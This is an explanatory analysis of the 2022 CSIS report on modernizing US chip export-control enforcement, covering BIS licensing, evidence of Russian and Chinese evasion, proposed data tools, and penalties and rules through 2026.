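# The 2022 CSIS report on modernizing enforcement of U.S. chip export controls

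## The report, its authors and the agency it describes

In December 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, by Gregory C. Allen, Emily Benson and William Alan Reinsch. The report is about enforcing export controls, the rules by which the U.S. government bans or licenses foreign sales of sensitive goods such as advanced computer chips. Allen directed the institute's project on AI governance. Benson and Reinsch worked on international trade, and Reinsch had run the government's export control agency in the 1990s.

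The three authors argued that the debate in Washington had focused almost entirely on which exports to ban and when, and had neglected whether the government could enforce the bans. A ban keeps a chip out of a Russian missile factory only if somebody notices that the buyer is lying. The authors thought the United States was badly equipped to notice, and they blamed decades of underinvestment in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that polices these exports. They asked Congress to give it another $44.6 million a year.

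The authors believed that controls can work. In 2018, U.S. restrictions cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American-designed chips, and within months the fast-growing, profitable firm was close to bankruptcy. But the authors warned against generalizing too much from that case. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so regulators have few sellers to watch, while cheap parts sold in bulk are much harder to track.

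### How a sale passes through BIS

BIS controls "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, along with certain firearms and commercial satellite items. When a U.S. company receives an order for an electronic component from an overseas distributor, its own staff make the first check. They look up the component on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled items, compare the buyer's name with the government's lists of restricted parties, and decide whether the sale needs a license. Usually it does not. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), licensed goods made up 0.4 percent of U.S. exports, or $7.4 billion, in fiscal year 2021, which ended that September. Another 0.9 percent were exported under license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license.

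If the sale does need a license, the company sends BIS an application describing the buyer, the seller and the goods. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the next steps. BIS screens the parties against internal watch lists and may have officials check the buyer in person. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without a decision. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute procedure. BIS then records the result, sometimes attaching conditions to the license. After the goods ship, BIS may make a second end-use check to see whether they are where they should be. The agency's special agents investigate suspected violations and can seek criminal or administrative penalties.

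The budget document gives these results for fiscal year 2021:

| Outcome | Applications | Share | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 35,630 | 86.0% | $340.5 billion |
| Returned without action | 5,109 | 12.3% | $798.6 billion |
| Denied | 707 | 1.7% | $122.1 billion |
| All | 41,446 | 100% | $1.3 trillion |

The denial rate of 1.7 percent may overstate how lax BIS was. The same table shows that approvals made up only about 27 percent of the total value, because the applications BIS denied or returned were on average far larger than those it approved. Exporters also have little reason to prepare applications they expect BIS to deny. The State Department, which licenses weapons exports, denied only 0.7 percent of applications that year, according to *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The approval rate also reveals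 little about evasion, because an evader either poses as an acceptable buyer or never applies.

The Entity List is the agency's main tool against particular buyers. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that U.S. officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to ship them the specified goods needs a license first. At the end of fiscal year 2021 it had more than 1,700 active entries. BIS approved about two-thirds of the applications involving listed Chinese parties between 2018 and 2023 (2,641 of 3,934), according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024). The list's weakness is that it identifies parties by name, so an exporter who screens buyers against it will miss the people behind a listed firm if they trade under a new name.

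### Why the work grew in 2022

Two sets of rules changed the agency's job within eight months. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS imposed new license requirements on exports to Russia, with a policy of refusing most applications. It also wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule for Russia. That rule extends U.S. licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology. BIS issued four more rules within a week, including one that added 91 entities in Russia to the Entity List.

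The October 7 controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and supercomputers. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, discussed them three weeks later at a Center for a New American Security event, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Earlier rules had mostly depended on who the buyer was and what the exporter knew about the intended use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian technology at the service of the armed forces, made that test hard to apply, as the Commerce Department acknowledged when it announced the change. The new rules apply to China as a whole, so officials no longer have to judge whether a Shanghai cloud company serves the army, but they now have to watch for chips reaching China through other countries.

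By count, the extra licensing was modest. BIS expected the October rules to bring at least 1,600 more applications a year, under 4 percent of the 2021 total. What grew was the difficulty of the work. Applications involving China took about 77 days on average in fiscal year 2022, Shepardson reported for Reuters, against about 40 days for all applications; the year before, the overall average had been 26. Later figures from GAO fit this reading. In 2023 BIS processed 37,943 applications, fewer than in 2021, but it added 465 parties to the Entity List, where in 2021 it had added 160. The agency had also taken over the licensing of many firearms exports from the State Department, and CSIS found that no staff or money had come with the task. (CSIS dates that transfer to 2021. GAO gives March 2020.)

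### Interviews, funders and reception

The authors interviewed more than 50 people: current and former officials of BIS and other agencies, executives at companies that BIS regulates, and technology specialists. They quote nearly all of them anonymously, and they do not publish their questions or say how many people held a given view. At officials' request, they left out most details about which open data sources BIS uses, because Russia and China have changed their methods after earlier disclosures. Their other sources were budget documents, trade statistics and other organizations' investigations.

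That is a sensible way to study an agency whose tools outsiders cannot inspect, but readers have to take the account of failing databases and spreadsheet work largely on trust. Some of the people who gave that account stood to gain from a larger BIS budget, because the agency's staff would get better tools and more colleagues and technology firms could sell to the agency.

The report's funding raises the same concern more sharply. CSIS credits "generous support" from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and from Accrete AI, which sells the kind of software the report recommends. Both also supported the launch event, CSIS's *Improving Export Controls Enforcement Using Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Accrete states on its website that it and Schmidt Futures "co-commissioned" the work, a stronger word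 than "support", and then immediately advertises Argus, its product for finding hidden routes around export controls. It also promises a tenfold gain in analyst productivity, the top of CSIS's estimated range of 5 to 10 times.

None of this shows that the findings are wrong. CSIS attributes the conclusions solely to the authors, who recommend no particular product, and the claim that BIS had poor tools does not depend on Accrete's statements. The interest matters most for the estimates of how much the software would achieve and what it should cost. The authors drew partly on technology providers for these estimates, so they need outside support before anyone relies on them.

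CSIS shared the report first with Axios and published it on Monday, 5 December 2022. Some citations give November, but Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022) support the December date. Estevez appeared at the launch the next day and said he "wholeheartedly concurred" with the call for more funding. His support is weak evidence that BIS needed the money, because agency heads have an interest in bigger budgets. He also said that one of his first reactions on arriving at BIS had been "woah, we need some automated tools". That remark is stronger evidence, because he was conceding a shortcoming in the agency he ran. He added, however, that BIS shares the work with customs officers and the FBI.

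### The evidence of evasion

To show that weak enforcement had consequences, the authors drew on three investigations by other groups. Two of them involved taking Russian weapons apart.

Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the War in Ukraine* (2021) is based on three years of work by a British organization that traces the supply of weapons into war zones. With the cooperation of the Security Service of Ukraine, its teams examined 43 weapons, 4,890 units of ammunition, and drones and vehicles that Ukrainian forces had recovered in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2019. They photographed markings and asked governments and manufacturers to trace selected items. Almost all the guns were made in Russia, but the drones contained foreign electronics, cameras and engines. The investigators identified independent Russian distributors that had bought such technology for defense and security customers.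 In a later dispatch, *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022), the group counted more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian manufacturers in equipment that Russia had used since the invasion. Many dated from after 2014, when the first sanctions over Ukraine began, and some from as late as 2021.

A part made in 2018 cannot have come from a stockpile built before 2014, so it is solid evidence that Russia kept buying. It is weaker evidence that anyone broke a rule, because much of the trade was still legal. Euronews (2022) reported that Russia built up stocks before the 2022 invasion, when commerce with Europe and the United States was "mostly unencumbered".

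The second group, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense institute, comes closer to proving evasion. For *Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, researchers inspected Russian equipment that Ukraine had captured or Russia had fired. They found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 systems, and at least 80 of those kinds, or about 18 percent, were subject to U.S. export controls. They concluded that Russia's arms industry had evaded the controls for decades. But according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022), many of the other parts also go into household goods such as microwave ovens and need no license. Better detection of disguised buyers would not stop sales of chips that anyone may lawfully buy. CSIS also concedes that Russia probably acquired most of the U.S. microelectronics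 in its weapons before the controls tightened in 2014.

The authors made a good forecast of how Russian buyers would respond to the new export controls. In mid-2022 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had called the controls "crippling", citing a fall of more than 90 percent in U.S. exports of controlled goods to Russia. The authors thought this premature and expected the buyers to shift to third countries. Byrne (2024) told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that in many cases Russian imports of microelectronics and other components had increased drastically after the invasion, through Hong Kong, China, Turkey, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, was still examining the failure of international efforts to stop such procurement three years after the report appeared.

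The evidence on China is thinner, and the CSIS report misreads its source. For CSET's *Silicon Twist*, researchers went through 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. CSIS describes these as purchases made "in defiance of U.S. restrictions", but CSET had concluded that probably none of the 97 chips needed a license from the United States or any other government. Most were graphics processors, which the rules of the time did not control, and none of the seven Chinese suppliers was on the Entity List. The contracts exposed a gap in the law that better enforcement could not have closed.

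Part of the argument holds despite the mistake. The agency is responsible for keeping the Entity List up to date, and the absence of seven military suppliers suggests that it was falling behind. Ryan Fedasiuk, the lead author of the CSET study, told the news site FedScoop that "this is a resource problem" and that the government needed more analysts who read Chinese. His team also proposed controlling chips by their technical characteristics instead of by buyer, which is roughly what the October 7 controls later did.

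Those controls were two months old when the report came out, and the authors acknowledged that it was too early to assess them. In 2022, the case for spending more on enforcement against China therefore rested mainly on an analogy with Russia. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, later provided direct evidence from Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for about $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, while obscuring their ties to military and intelligence bodies. The total is small, but it covers only purchases that appeared in the contracts C4ADS reviewed.

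## Finding the real buyer: data and analysis tools

Former Commerce and intelligence officials told CSIS that the Russian or Chinese military sometimes needs only a few days to set up a shell company that hides the real buyer. BIS may need years to expose the company, if it ever does.

Much of the delay comes from building a case for the Entity List. Once BIS analysts suspect a firm, they must document its ties to a foreign military or intelligence service, review its technology and licensing history, and estimate what refusing to supply it would achieve, since a foreign competitor might supply it instead. CSIS found that this takes weeks or months per firm and that only a few analysts do the work. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury then votes on the case, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025). By the time a shell company appears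 on the list, it may have been buying for years, and its owners can start another. One former official thought thousands of firms belonged on the list and were missing only because BIS lacked the resources to analyze them.

Better software could speed up the search for documents, but officials would still have to weigh the evidence and vote. The pace of listing also depends on policy. Additions fell from 465 in 2023 to 142 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, with no sign that the agency's software had gotten worse.

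Exporters do most of the checking, but they cannot easily fill the gap because they screen buyers against the same Entity List the government uses. One industry interviewee told CSIS that if the government objects to a buyer, "they have to tell us that". CSIS concluded that no amount of private spending could make up for a list that is slow to be updated. This is true of screening by name but too strong as a general claim, because a seller can notice things that BIS never sees, such as a customer who cannot explain what a part is for. However, a company that investigates more than the law requires may lose sales to one that does not.

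### Three sources of data

The CSIS report sorts the information BIS needs into three groups: the Commerce Department's own records, data from other agencies, and data that anyone can find or buy. It identifies serious problems with all three.

The main government database of trade transactions held tens of billions of records, but several interviewees said that running the same search twice might return different results because parts of the system kept crashing. New analysts took a long time to learn it. The department's data also covered only direct exports from the United States, so if a distributor in Turkey resold an American chip to Russia, the resale would not appear.

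In August 2024, BIS demonstrated some of its systems to Senate staff, who had requested this for the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The core systems dated from 2006, and BIS had kept them running with patches. Licensing officers could search for only one entity at a time, and some fields required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts would run overlapping searches, export the partial results to Excel and compare their spreadsheets. Investigators had a separate system for case files that could not search the text inside documents, so they had to open the files one by one.

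The Senate staff concluded that every problem CSIS had described still existed. This is better evidence than anonymous interviews, although the staff worked for the subcommittee's Democratic majority, which wanted Congress to give BIS more money. Their detailed examples also come from the licensing and case-file systems, so they do not separately confirm the story about the trade database.

Intelligence officials and others told CSIS that BIS's old tools made it hard to send the agency information or get any back. GAO found a similar problem in June 2025 when it examined how the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review license applications. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified Defense Department system. It keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a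 limited number of Defense and Energy staff can open. Energy officials said they did not always know that such a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denying an application just to trigger the dispute procedure, which let them get the full information.

BIS officials acknowledged to GAO that no single system held all the information reviewers needed, but said the Defense Department was responsible for improving information-sharing in the classified system. BIS could therefore buy excellent software for its own analysts without fully solving this problem.

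CSIS thought the agency was weakest in its use of open and commercial data. Analysts relied on ordinary search engines, mainly Google, and pasted what they found into outdated versions of Excel. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and the Treasury were far ahead in using such data. Outside researchers at CSET and C4ADS have also used it, tracing chips to Chinese military buyers through procurement records without access to the U.S. government's files.

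### How the proposed system would work

CSIS wanted BIS to bring all three sources together. The report's example of a disguised buyer is an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" with the same phone number as a known supplier of engines to the Russian military. If this firm ordered American electronics, the exporter would check its name against the Entity List, find nothing and ship the goods.

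In the proposed system, BIS would have collected records from company and shareholder registers, customs offices, shipping firms, courts and procurement databases. It would have combined them with restricted government data and converted everything into machine-readable formats. The tractor firm's registration and the engine supplier's military contract would be in the same place, though perhaps in different alphabets and with the phone number formatted differently.

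The next step, entity resolution, is working out whether records from different sources describe the same person or firm, or related ones. The software puts the two phone numbers into a common format and finds that they match. It also compares addresses, owners and email accounts, allowing for misspelled streets and for birth dates with the day and month reversed. Each extra match makes a real connection more likely.

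The software then stores the results in a knowledge graph, a database that holds people, firms and shipments as points and the relationships between them as links. Here, links connect the tractor firm to the phone number, the number to the engine supplier, and the supplier to the Russian military. An analyst can follow this chain in one search, or look for other firms with similar connections to the same military customer. With separate spreadsheets, the analyst would first have to guess which ones to compare.

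The connection would set off an alert. CSIS also wanted alerts about licenses that BIS had already approved, for example when a Chinese company buys a previously acceptable customer. Every alert would include the source of each fact so that BIS could defend its decision in court. A person would still make the decision. Before BIS refused a license, sent someone to visit the firm or started work on a listing, an analyst would check whether the two firms merely shared an office building or an accountant, or whether the phone company had reassigned an old number.

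Little of this example requires artificial intelligence. Once both records are in one database and the numbers are in the same format, an ordinary search will find the match. The hard part is obtaining and cleaning the records, which CSIS counted among the main costs. Machine learning is more useful when the clues are less exact, such as names transliterated from Chinese or Russian. The example is also easy because a careful evader would get a second phone. One person interviewed for the report warned that once investigators catch the careless evaders, the others have a reason to become more sophisticated.

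### False alarms

Even an accurate tool would flag many honest firms, because honest firms far outnumber shell companies. CSIS gave no error rates, so the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose BIS screens 1,000,000 foreign firms, of which 1,000 are shell companies. The tool catches 90 percent of the shell companies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other firms.

| Hypothetical result | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
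|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other firms | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All firms | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged firms, or about 8 percent, are shell companies. The tool is still useful, because that is about 80 times the rate among all firms, which is 0.1 percent. But an 8 percent chance is too low to justify blocking a sale. Analysts would have to clear thousands of innocent firms before passing the remaining cases to the agency's agents, who would then have more to investigate.

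BIS could avoid many false flags by screening a narrower group. Suppose it ran the same tool on 20,000 firms that had recently begun ordering sensitive parts, and that all 1,000 shell companies were among them. The tool would again catch 900, but it would wrongly flag only 190 others, so about 83 percent of its flags would be right. Picking the right group may matter more than improving the algorithm. To pick it, BIS needs reliable trade data, including data on resales abroad.

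### The claim of 5 to 10 times greater productivity

The 2022 CSIS report says that "relatively modest investments" could make analysts 5 to 10 times more productive. This estimate appears in the executive summary without a calculation. The closest thing to a basis for it is one interviewee's remark that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. The authors hoped new technology would reverse the proportions.

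If an officer's output is proportional to the time spent on analysis, raising that time from 20 to 80 percent of working hours would quadruple output. An officer who never had to search for information and spent all their time on analysis would produce only five times as much. To produce ten times as much while spending 80 percent of their time on analysis, the officer would also need to get 2.5 times as much done per hour.

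That is possible, since automatic translation and a ready-made chain of evidence would speed up the analysis too. But CSIS reported no trial comparing analysts' work on similar cases with and without such tools. The Senate subcommittee later repeated the 80/20 split as an estimate by BIS personnel, but it was citing CSIS, so it did not independently confirm the figure.

A trial would need a measure of productivity, and CSIS did not say what it meant by the term. Confirmed shell companies per month of an analyst's time would be a better measure than the number of alerts. A system can easily produce ten times as many alerts, but most of them would be wrong at the error rates in the hypothetical example.

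### What BIS was using by 2026

Public documents give little sign that BIS has built anything like the proposed system. GAO reported small improvements to the licensing database and a request for $3.5 million in the 2025 budget to begin a broader modernization. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request*, BIS asked for $112 million more than it received in 2024, but the two proposed increases were for enforcement staff and engineers. BIS wrote that its enforcement arm was "working to analyze more efficiently" the data the government already had.

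BIS head Kessler (2026) named no data system or AI tool in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared testimony to a House committee in July. He said enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle. The agency's budget request still included 57 positions for generating more leads and prosecuting cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS may have modern tools that he didn't mention, because it has good reason not to advertise its methods. But Congress was still considering a House bill, H.R. 4920, that would require BIS to replace its main systems and adopt more commercial data, according to a summary by CongressDocket.

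In August 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a more modest use of AI. It urged BIS to test large language models on classifying goods, which means deciding which entry in the control list covers an item. For IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a few sample questions and gave it access to the federal regulations. The model recognized an Nvidia AI board from a picture and correctly classified a chipmaking machine from its name. However, it sometimes relied on hints in the questions, and the researchers called for tests with realistic paperwork.

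IAPS also noted that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so a model saves no labor unless it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. The search for shell companies is more promising in this respect, because an analyst might never find one shared phone number among billions of records but could check it fairly quickly once software pointed it out.

### Listing by ownership

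BIS has also tried to restrict shell companies without making a separate case against each one. Before the Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, Entity List restrictions on a firm covered its branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign firm at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties. It adds their stakes together, so the restrictions apply if one listed company owns 30 percent of a firm and another owns 25 percent.

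Legally, this removes the delay, because a new subsidiary comes under the restrictions on the day its listed owner sets it up, without an evidence package or a vote. BIS explained in the Federal Register that listing affiliates one at a time had taken substantial effort and that listed companies could keep creating new ones. The agency borrowed the 50 percent test from the Treasury's sanctions rules, which exporters were already supposed to follow.

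The Affiliates Rule still leaves exporters to find out who owns the buyer. BIS can penalize them for an illegal shipment even if they did not know about the owner. An exporter who knows that a listed party has a stake in the buyer, but not how large it is, must find out, apply for a license or find an exception before shipping. BIS admitted that checking ownership would take more work than checking names, and that accurate ownership data is hard to get in some countries. CSIS's industry interviewee had wanted the government to identify the forbidden buyers itself.

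An evader can also keep a listed company's stake at 49 percent or put the shares in somebody else's name. BIS told exporters to treat large minority stakes, shared board members and other signs of control as warnings that call for further checks, but these do not trigger the restrictions automatically. The rule would cover the "tractor manufacturer" only if the engine supplier was itself listed and owned at least half of it. The shared phone number might help an analyst discover that ownership, but it would not prove it. Proof of ownership is enough for the restrictions to apply, but finding it still requires better data, and the tools CSIS described would help.

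The rule was in force for only about six weeks, during which a temporary license exempted some transactions. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to a second notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, the old standard therefore applies again, and a listed company's legally separate subsidiary is not subject to the Entity List restrictions unless BIS has listed it by name.

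BIS gave no reason for the extension, but the rule had become part of a trade truce with China. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that Beijing had extended the suspension of its tariffs, port fees and restrictions on American companies for the same two months. Whether the Affiliates Rule returns in January may depend more on those negotiations than on how well it catches disguised buyers.

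## Inspecting, investigating and penalizing: agents and the will to use them

CSIS asked for 48 more enforcement positions as well as new software. It found that analysts, even with their old tools, were already naming more suspects than the enforcement staff could follow up. New software could help the staff decide which cases to take first, but it would also turn up more suspected shell companies for them to visit or criminally investigate, so the backlog would grow without more staff.

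### What agents and officers do

Special agents investigate from offices in the United States. They can subpoena records, execute warrants, run undercover operations and make arrests. Export control officers work abroad, usually at an embassy or consulate. They carry out most end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a buyer is a real business and what it did with the goods.

BIS officials told the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in 2024 that about a quarter of checks reveal a problem or are inconclusive. After a bad result, BIS puts the buyer's license applications on a watch list and may refuse them or seek to add the buyer to the Entity List. Agents also visit the American seller to find out what it knew.

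The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from just over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before, according to its annual report. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped. A later check can reveal that a server has disappeared, but it comes too late to prevent the loss.

Few people do this work. In 2022 a single officer often covered several countries or a whole region. By mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 officers in ten cities abroad, according to its budget request for 2026. BIS sends pairs of agents, known as Sentinel teams, to countries that no officer covers, where they usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. BIS told the Senate staff that it could visit these countries only every two or three years.

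The same budget request gives two figures for the domestic workload. In its summary, enforcement officers averaged 26 cases and another 19 leads each, while on a later page field agents averaged 23 cases. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had 6 to 10. BIS made this comparison while asking for money, and the agencies may count cases differently, but even 23 is more than double the top of that range.

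BIS said that 193 more agents would reduce its average caseload to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. It had about 150 criminal investigators with an average of 23 cases each, or roughly 3,450 in total. Dividing those among 343 agents gives about 10 each, but only if the new agents find no new cases. If all 48 of the positions CSIS wanted had gone to agents, the average would have been about 17. One person interviewed by CSIS thought that even 500 domestic investigators "would be overwhelmed". If so, BIS will have to choose its cases carefully however many agents it can realistically hire.

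By July 2026 the enforcement unit had 299 positions, up from 247 in 2024, and 25 officials overseas. The 299 positions include analysts and may include vacancies, so the increase does not necessarily mean 52 more agents at work. Kessler gave no new caseload figure in his prepared testimony, but he said the unit's resources were still "spread too thin".

### Was the problem money or will?

In December 2023 Representative Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a review that mainly blamed the decisions of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), BIS approved nearly every license for controlled technology bound for China, too often put business ahead of national security, and ignored advice from other departments that review applications.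 *The U.S. Must Use Its Export Controls*, an opinion article in The National Interest, argued that a larger budget would not fix this, because granting a license costs as much as denying one.

The review also found that nearly 98 percent of Commerce Control List items sent to China in 2020 went without a license, a figure quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. This was mostly because the rules allowed it, and more agents could not have changed the rules.

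Later events support McCaul on licensing. BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. The drop is large even allowing for the longer period, and it came before the agency's budget grew. But the government did not become stricter across the board. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that in January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy of presuming against licenses for some advanced chips. The agency also added no one to the Entity List in the first half of 2026.

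Stricter licensing does little against evaders. BIS needs evidence to act against them, and collecting it takes staff. To show that an exporter knew about a diversion, an agent may need emails, shipping records and a visit to the foreign buyer. An agent with 23 cases and a filing system that cannot search inside documents may settle for a warning letter, which can look to outsiders like a lack of will.

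McCaul's review conceded part of this, calling BIS understaffed and proposing license fees to support enforcement. A former official told McCaul's staff that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's tenure.

The Senate subcommittee investigated both explanations. Its inquiry began in September 2023 with AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, four American chipmakers whose products kept turning up in Russian weapons. Over 15 months the staff reviewed thousands of pages of company and BIS records, questioned officials and compared the companies' exports with the agency's inspections.

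The inquiry found that the four companies' combined exports to Armenia and Georgia, two suspected routes to Russia, nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. By 2023 their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 BIS made 1,304 checks worldwide related to Russian diversion, of which five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia.

The Senate staff blamed the shortage of checks on a lack of money. That is a plausible explanation for the low total, but less so for Georgia. Sentinel teams made about 20 percent of the 1,304 checks, or roughly 260, over two years. At their usual pace, a team of two could do that many in about ten weeks, and could have covered Georgia with one more week. Unless there was a diplomatic obstacle, BIS seems to have had other priorities.

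The staff also found that BIS was not using powers it already had. It published advice on how companies should prevent illegal exports but did not require them to follow it, and none of the four chipmakers fully followed it. Between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related companies. BIS officials replied that voluntary cooperation worked better than fixed rules and got companies to change quickly.

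The staff wanted mandatory programs with regular outside reviews, and pointed to a similar requirement in money-laundering law. This argument about will is stronger than the one about inspections, because companies could pay for the reviews and BIS would need few extra agents.

BIS had also made little use of its power to punish "knowing" violations. The law counts a company as knowing if it was aware of a high probability that a violation would occur, so a seller cannot avoid liability by ignoring obvious warnings. BIS told the staff it had never brought a case on that basis. In January 2024 a senior official promised larger fines, but 11 months later BIS had announced none.

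### The penalties of 2025 and 2026

The following year looked very different. These are the agency's own figures, by calendar year:

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

The larger budget for fiscal year 2026 cannot explain the increase, because BIS had not yet received the money. This is good evidence that BIS could have penalized more offenders with the resources it had. But enforcement changed less than the totals suggest.

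One company accounts for most of the rise in administrative penalties. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay BIS $95 million. Without that settlement, the 2025 administrative total would have been about $13 million, only slightly more than in 2024. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and its combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million, so the case accounts for part of the criminal total too. Indictments, which depend less on one large case, rose by 45 percent.

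The year 2024 was also an unusually low starting point. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, nearly as much as all the penalties of 2025 combined. McCaul still considered its action against Seagate insufficient, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*.

Some of the later penalties also came from work that began under the previous administration. BIS officials told Senate staff in June 2024 that bigger fines were coming. Kharon, a vendor of compliance data, described the penalties of early 2026 as the end of a series of long-running investigations. The new leadership still had to decide how aggressively to pursue cases. David Peters, the head of enforcement, told a House subcommittee that BIS had concentrated on areas where it expected to deter the most violations (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

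The Cadence case resembles what the Senate staff had asked for. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" that its customer, Central South CAD Center, was another name for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers noticed the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then supplied a related business. Cadence admitted to 61 violations.

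Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay a $252.5 million penalty, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). After one of its Chinese customers went on the Entity List, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. BIS said the company's compliance staff then decided the machines were Korean by using an import-law test that does not apply to export controls. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions, which implies sales of about $126 million.

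In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over sales to Huawei that it had voluntarily disclosed. Kessler said that by July, administrative penalties for 2026 were already double the 2025 total.

These companies had known addresses, large legal departments and records that investigators could examine. Penalizing them required a willingness to confront big exporters, but it is weak evidence that BIS can catch a trader who sets up a shell company in Malaysia and closes it six months later.

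Peters also asked Congress to raise the maximum administrative penalty, which is the greater of about $374,000 or twice the transaction's value. Suppose an exporter makes a 40 percent profit on an illegal sale and risks only a fine of twice the sale's value. The sale is profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below 20 percent. Doubling the maximum would cut that threshold to 10 percent, but BIS would still have to catch one sale in ten to remove the expected profit. Exporters also risk prosecution and the loss of export privileges, but only if they are caught.

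### AI servers and the November 2026 rule

In the largest smuggling case so far, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of AI servers made by the American company Super Micro. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board. According to the indictment, the servers went through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. BIS jointly led the investigation. Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

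Chinese companies could also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced AI chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a license, or they may lose access to future exports. The restriction does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

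The rule also requires a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Shipping these chips to a shell company in Malaysia now requires a license even if the company is not on the Entity List, although the company can still provide false information for the application.

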